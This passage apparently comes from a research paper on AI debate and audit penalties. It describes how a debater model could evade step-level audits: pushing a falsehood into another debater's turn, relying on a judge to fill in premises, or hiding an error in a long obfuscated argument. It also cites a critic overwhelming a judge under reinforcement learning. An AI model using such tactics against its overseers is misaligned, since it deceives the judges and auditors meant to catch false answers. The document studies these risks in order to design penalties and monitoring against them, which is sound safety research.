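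Alice could also lead someone else to state the falsehood, since the developer in the example penalizes only her tokens. If she asks Bob whether any part of the program passes empty lists and he wrongly says that none does, she can build on his answer, and the audit finds the false sentence in his turn. Bob has good reason to resist, because he loses every vote that she wins. The judge is an easier target, since a judge who fills in a missing premise leaves no false sentence in the transcript.

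The evidence that training would produce any of this is indirect, since nobody appears to have trained debaters with step-level penalties. People built obfuscated arguments in the physics debates, but they did so deliberately. The models that Hu and colleagues used were also instructed to mislead, and doing it well took some organization. On one news event, three cooperating roles achieved 77.0% acceptance, compared with 26.8% for a single model with one prompt.

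The closest evidence from training is the critic's overlong turns in early runs by Kenton and colleagues, which show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to overwhelm a judge even when it isn't instructed to. The researchers then set word limits for critiques and rebuttals but not for Alice's solution, where a 100-step argument would appear.

A developer who penalizes steps could watch for the problem by tracking the share of failed audits in which auditors cannot agree on a flawed step. If that share rises during training while the number of false answers stays the same, Alice is probably making her errors harder to find.

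### The case for penalizing the whole transcript

Some would argue that a transcript-level penalty is right for these cases. One model wrote every step of Alice's argument, so penalizing them all doesn't punish one party for another's mistake. The penalty also deters falsehoods without anyone having to locate the flaw. Alice loses 1 on average whether she puts the falsehood in one step or spreads it over 100, so she has no incentive to spread it. Holland and colleagues similarly conclude that overseers should judge the interaction as a whole, though their concern is hidden information rather than false answers.

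This reasoning is convincing for obfuscated arguments, and the theory of stability supports it. Making an argument depend on 100 uncertain steps is itself a fault, so it makes sense to discourage the whole pattern. The case is weaker for a contradiction or a shift in meaning, because the auditor can usually identify the later statement that caused the problem.

The penalty would also discourage some arguments worth keeping. If each of Alice's steps is 99.9% reliable, an honest 100-step argument still contains a false step 9.5% of the time, and audits that catch it give her an average penalty of 0.095. A developer might accept losing such arguments when they involve loose judgements about evidence, but it would be a real loss in mathematics, where a proof needs all of its steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as formal proofs for a computer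 to check, and debate only the rest.

A transcript-level penalty also works only if the auditor rejects the conclusion. An auditor can do this without understanding the argument when the conclusion can be tested directly, as with Alice's program or the primality of RSA-2048. If the argument is the only evidence for the conclusion, an auditor who reads every step may still miss the flaw, and then there is no penalty to assign.

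A developer can combine the two kinds of penalty, provided that hiding an error never lowers the expected penalty for it. When the auditor can name the false claim, that claim receives the penalty of 50. When the audit shows that the answer is wrong but not where the error is, every step receives 50. Either way, a false step loses 1 on average, and the heavy noise from penalising every step is limited to arguments where no one can locate the error. Auditors and locators would then need a way to report that an argument fails without naming a step. The ProcessBench mathematics test has no such option, so a model can do well on it without recognising this kind of argument.
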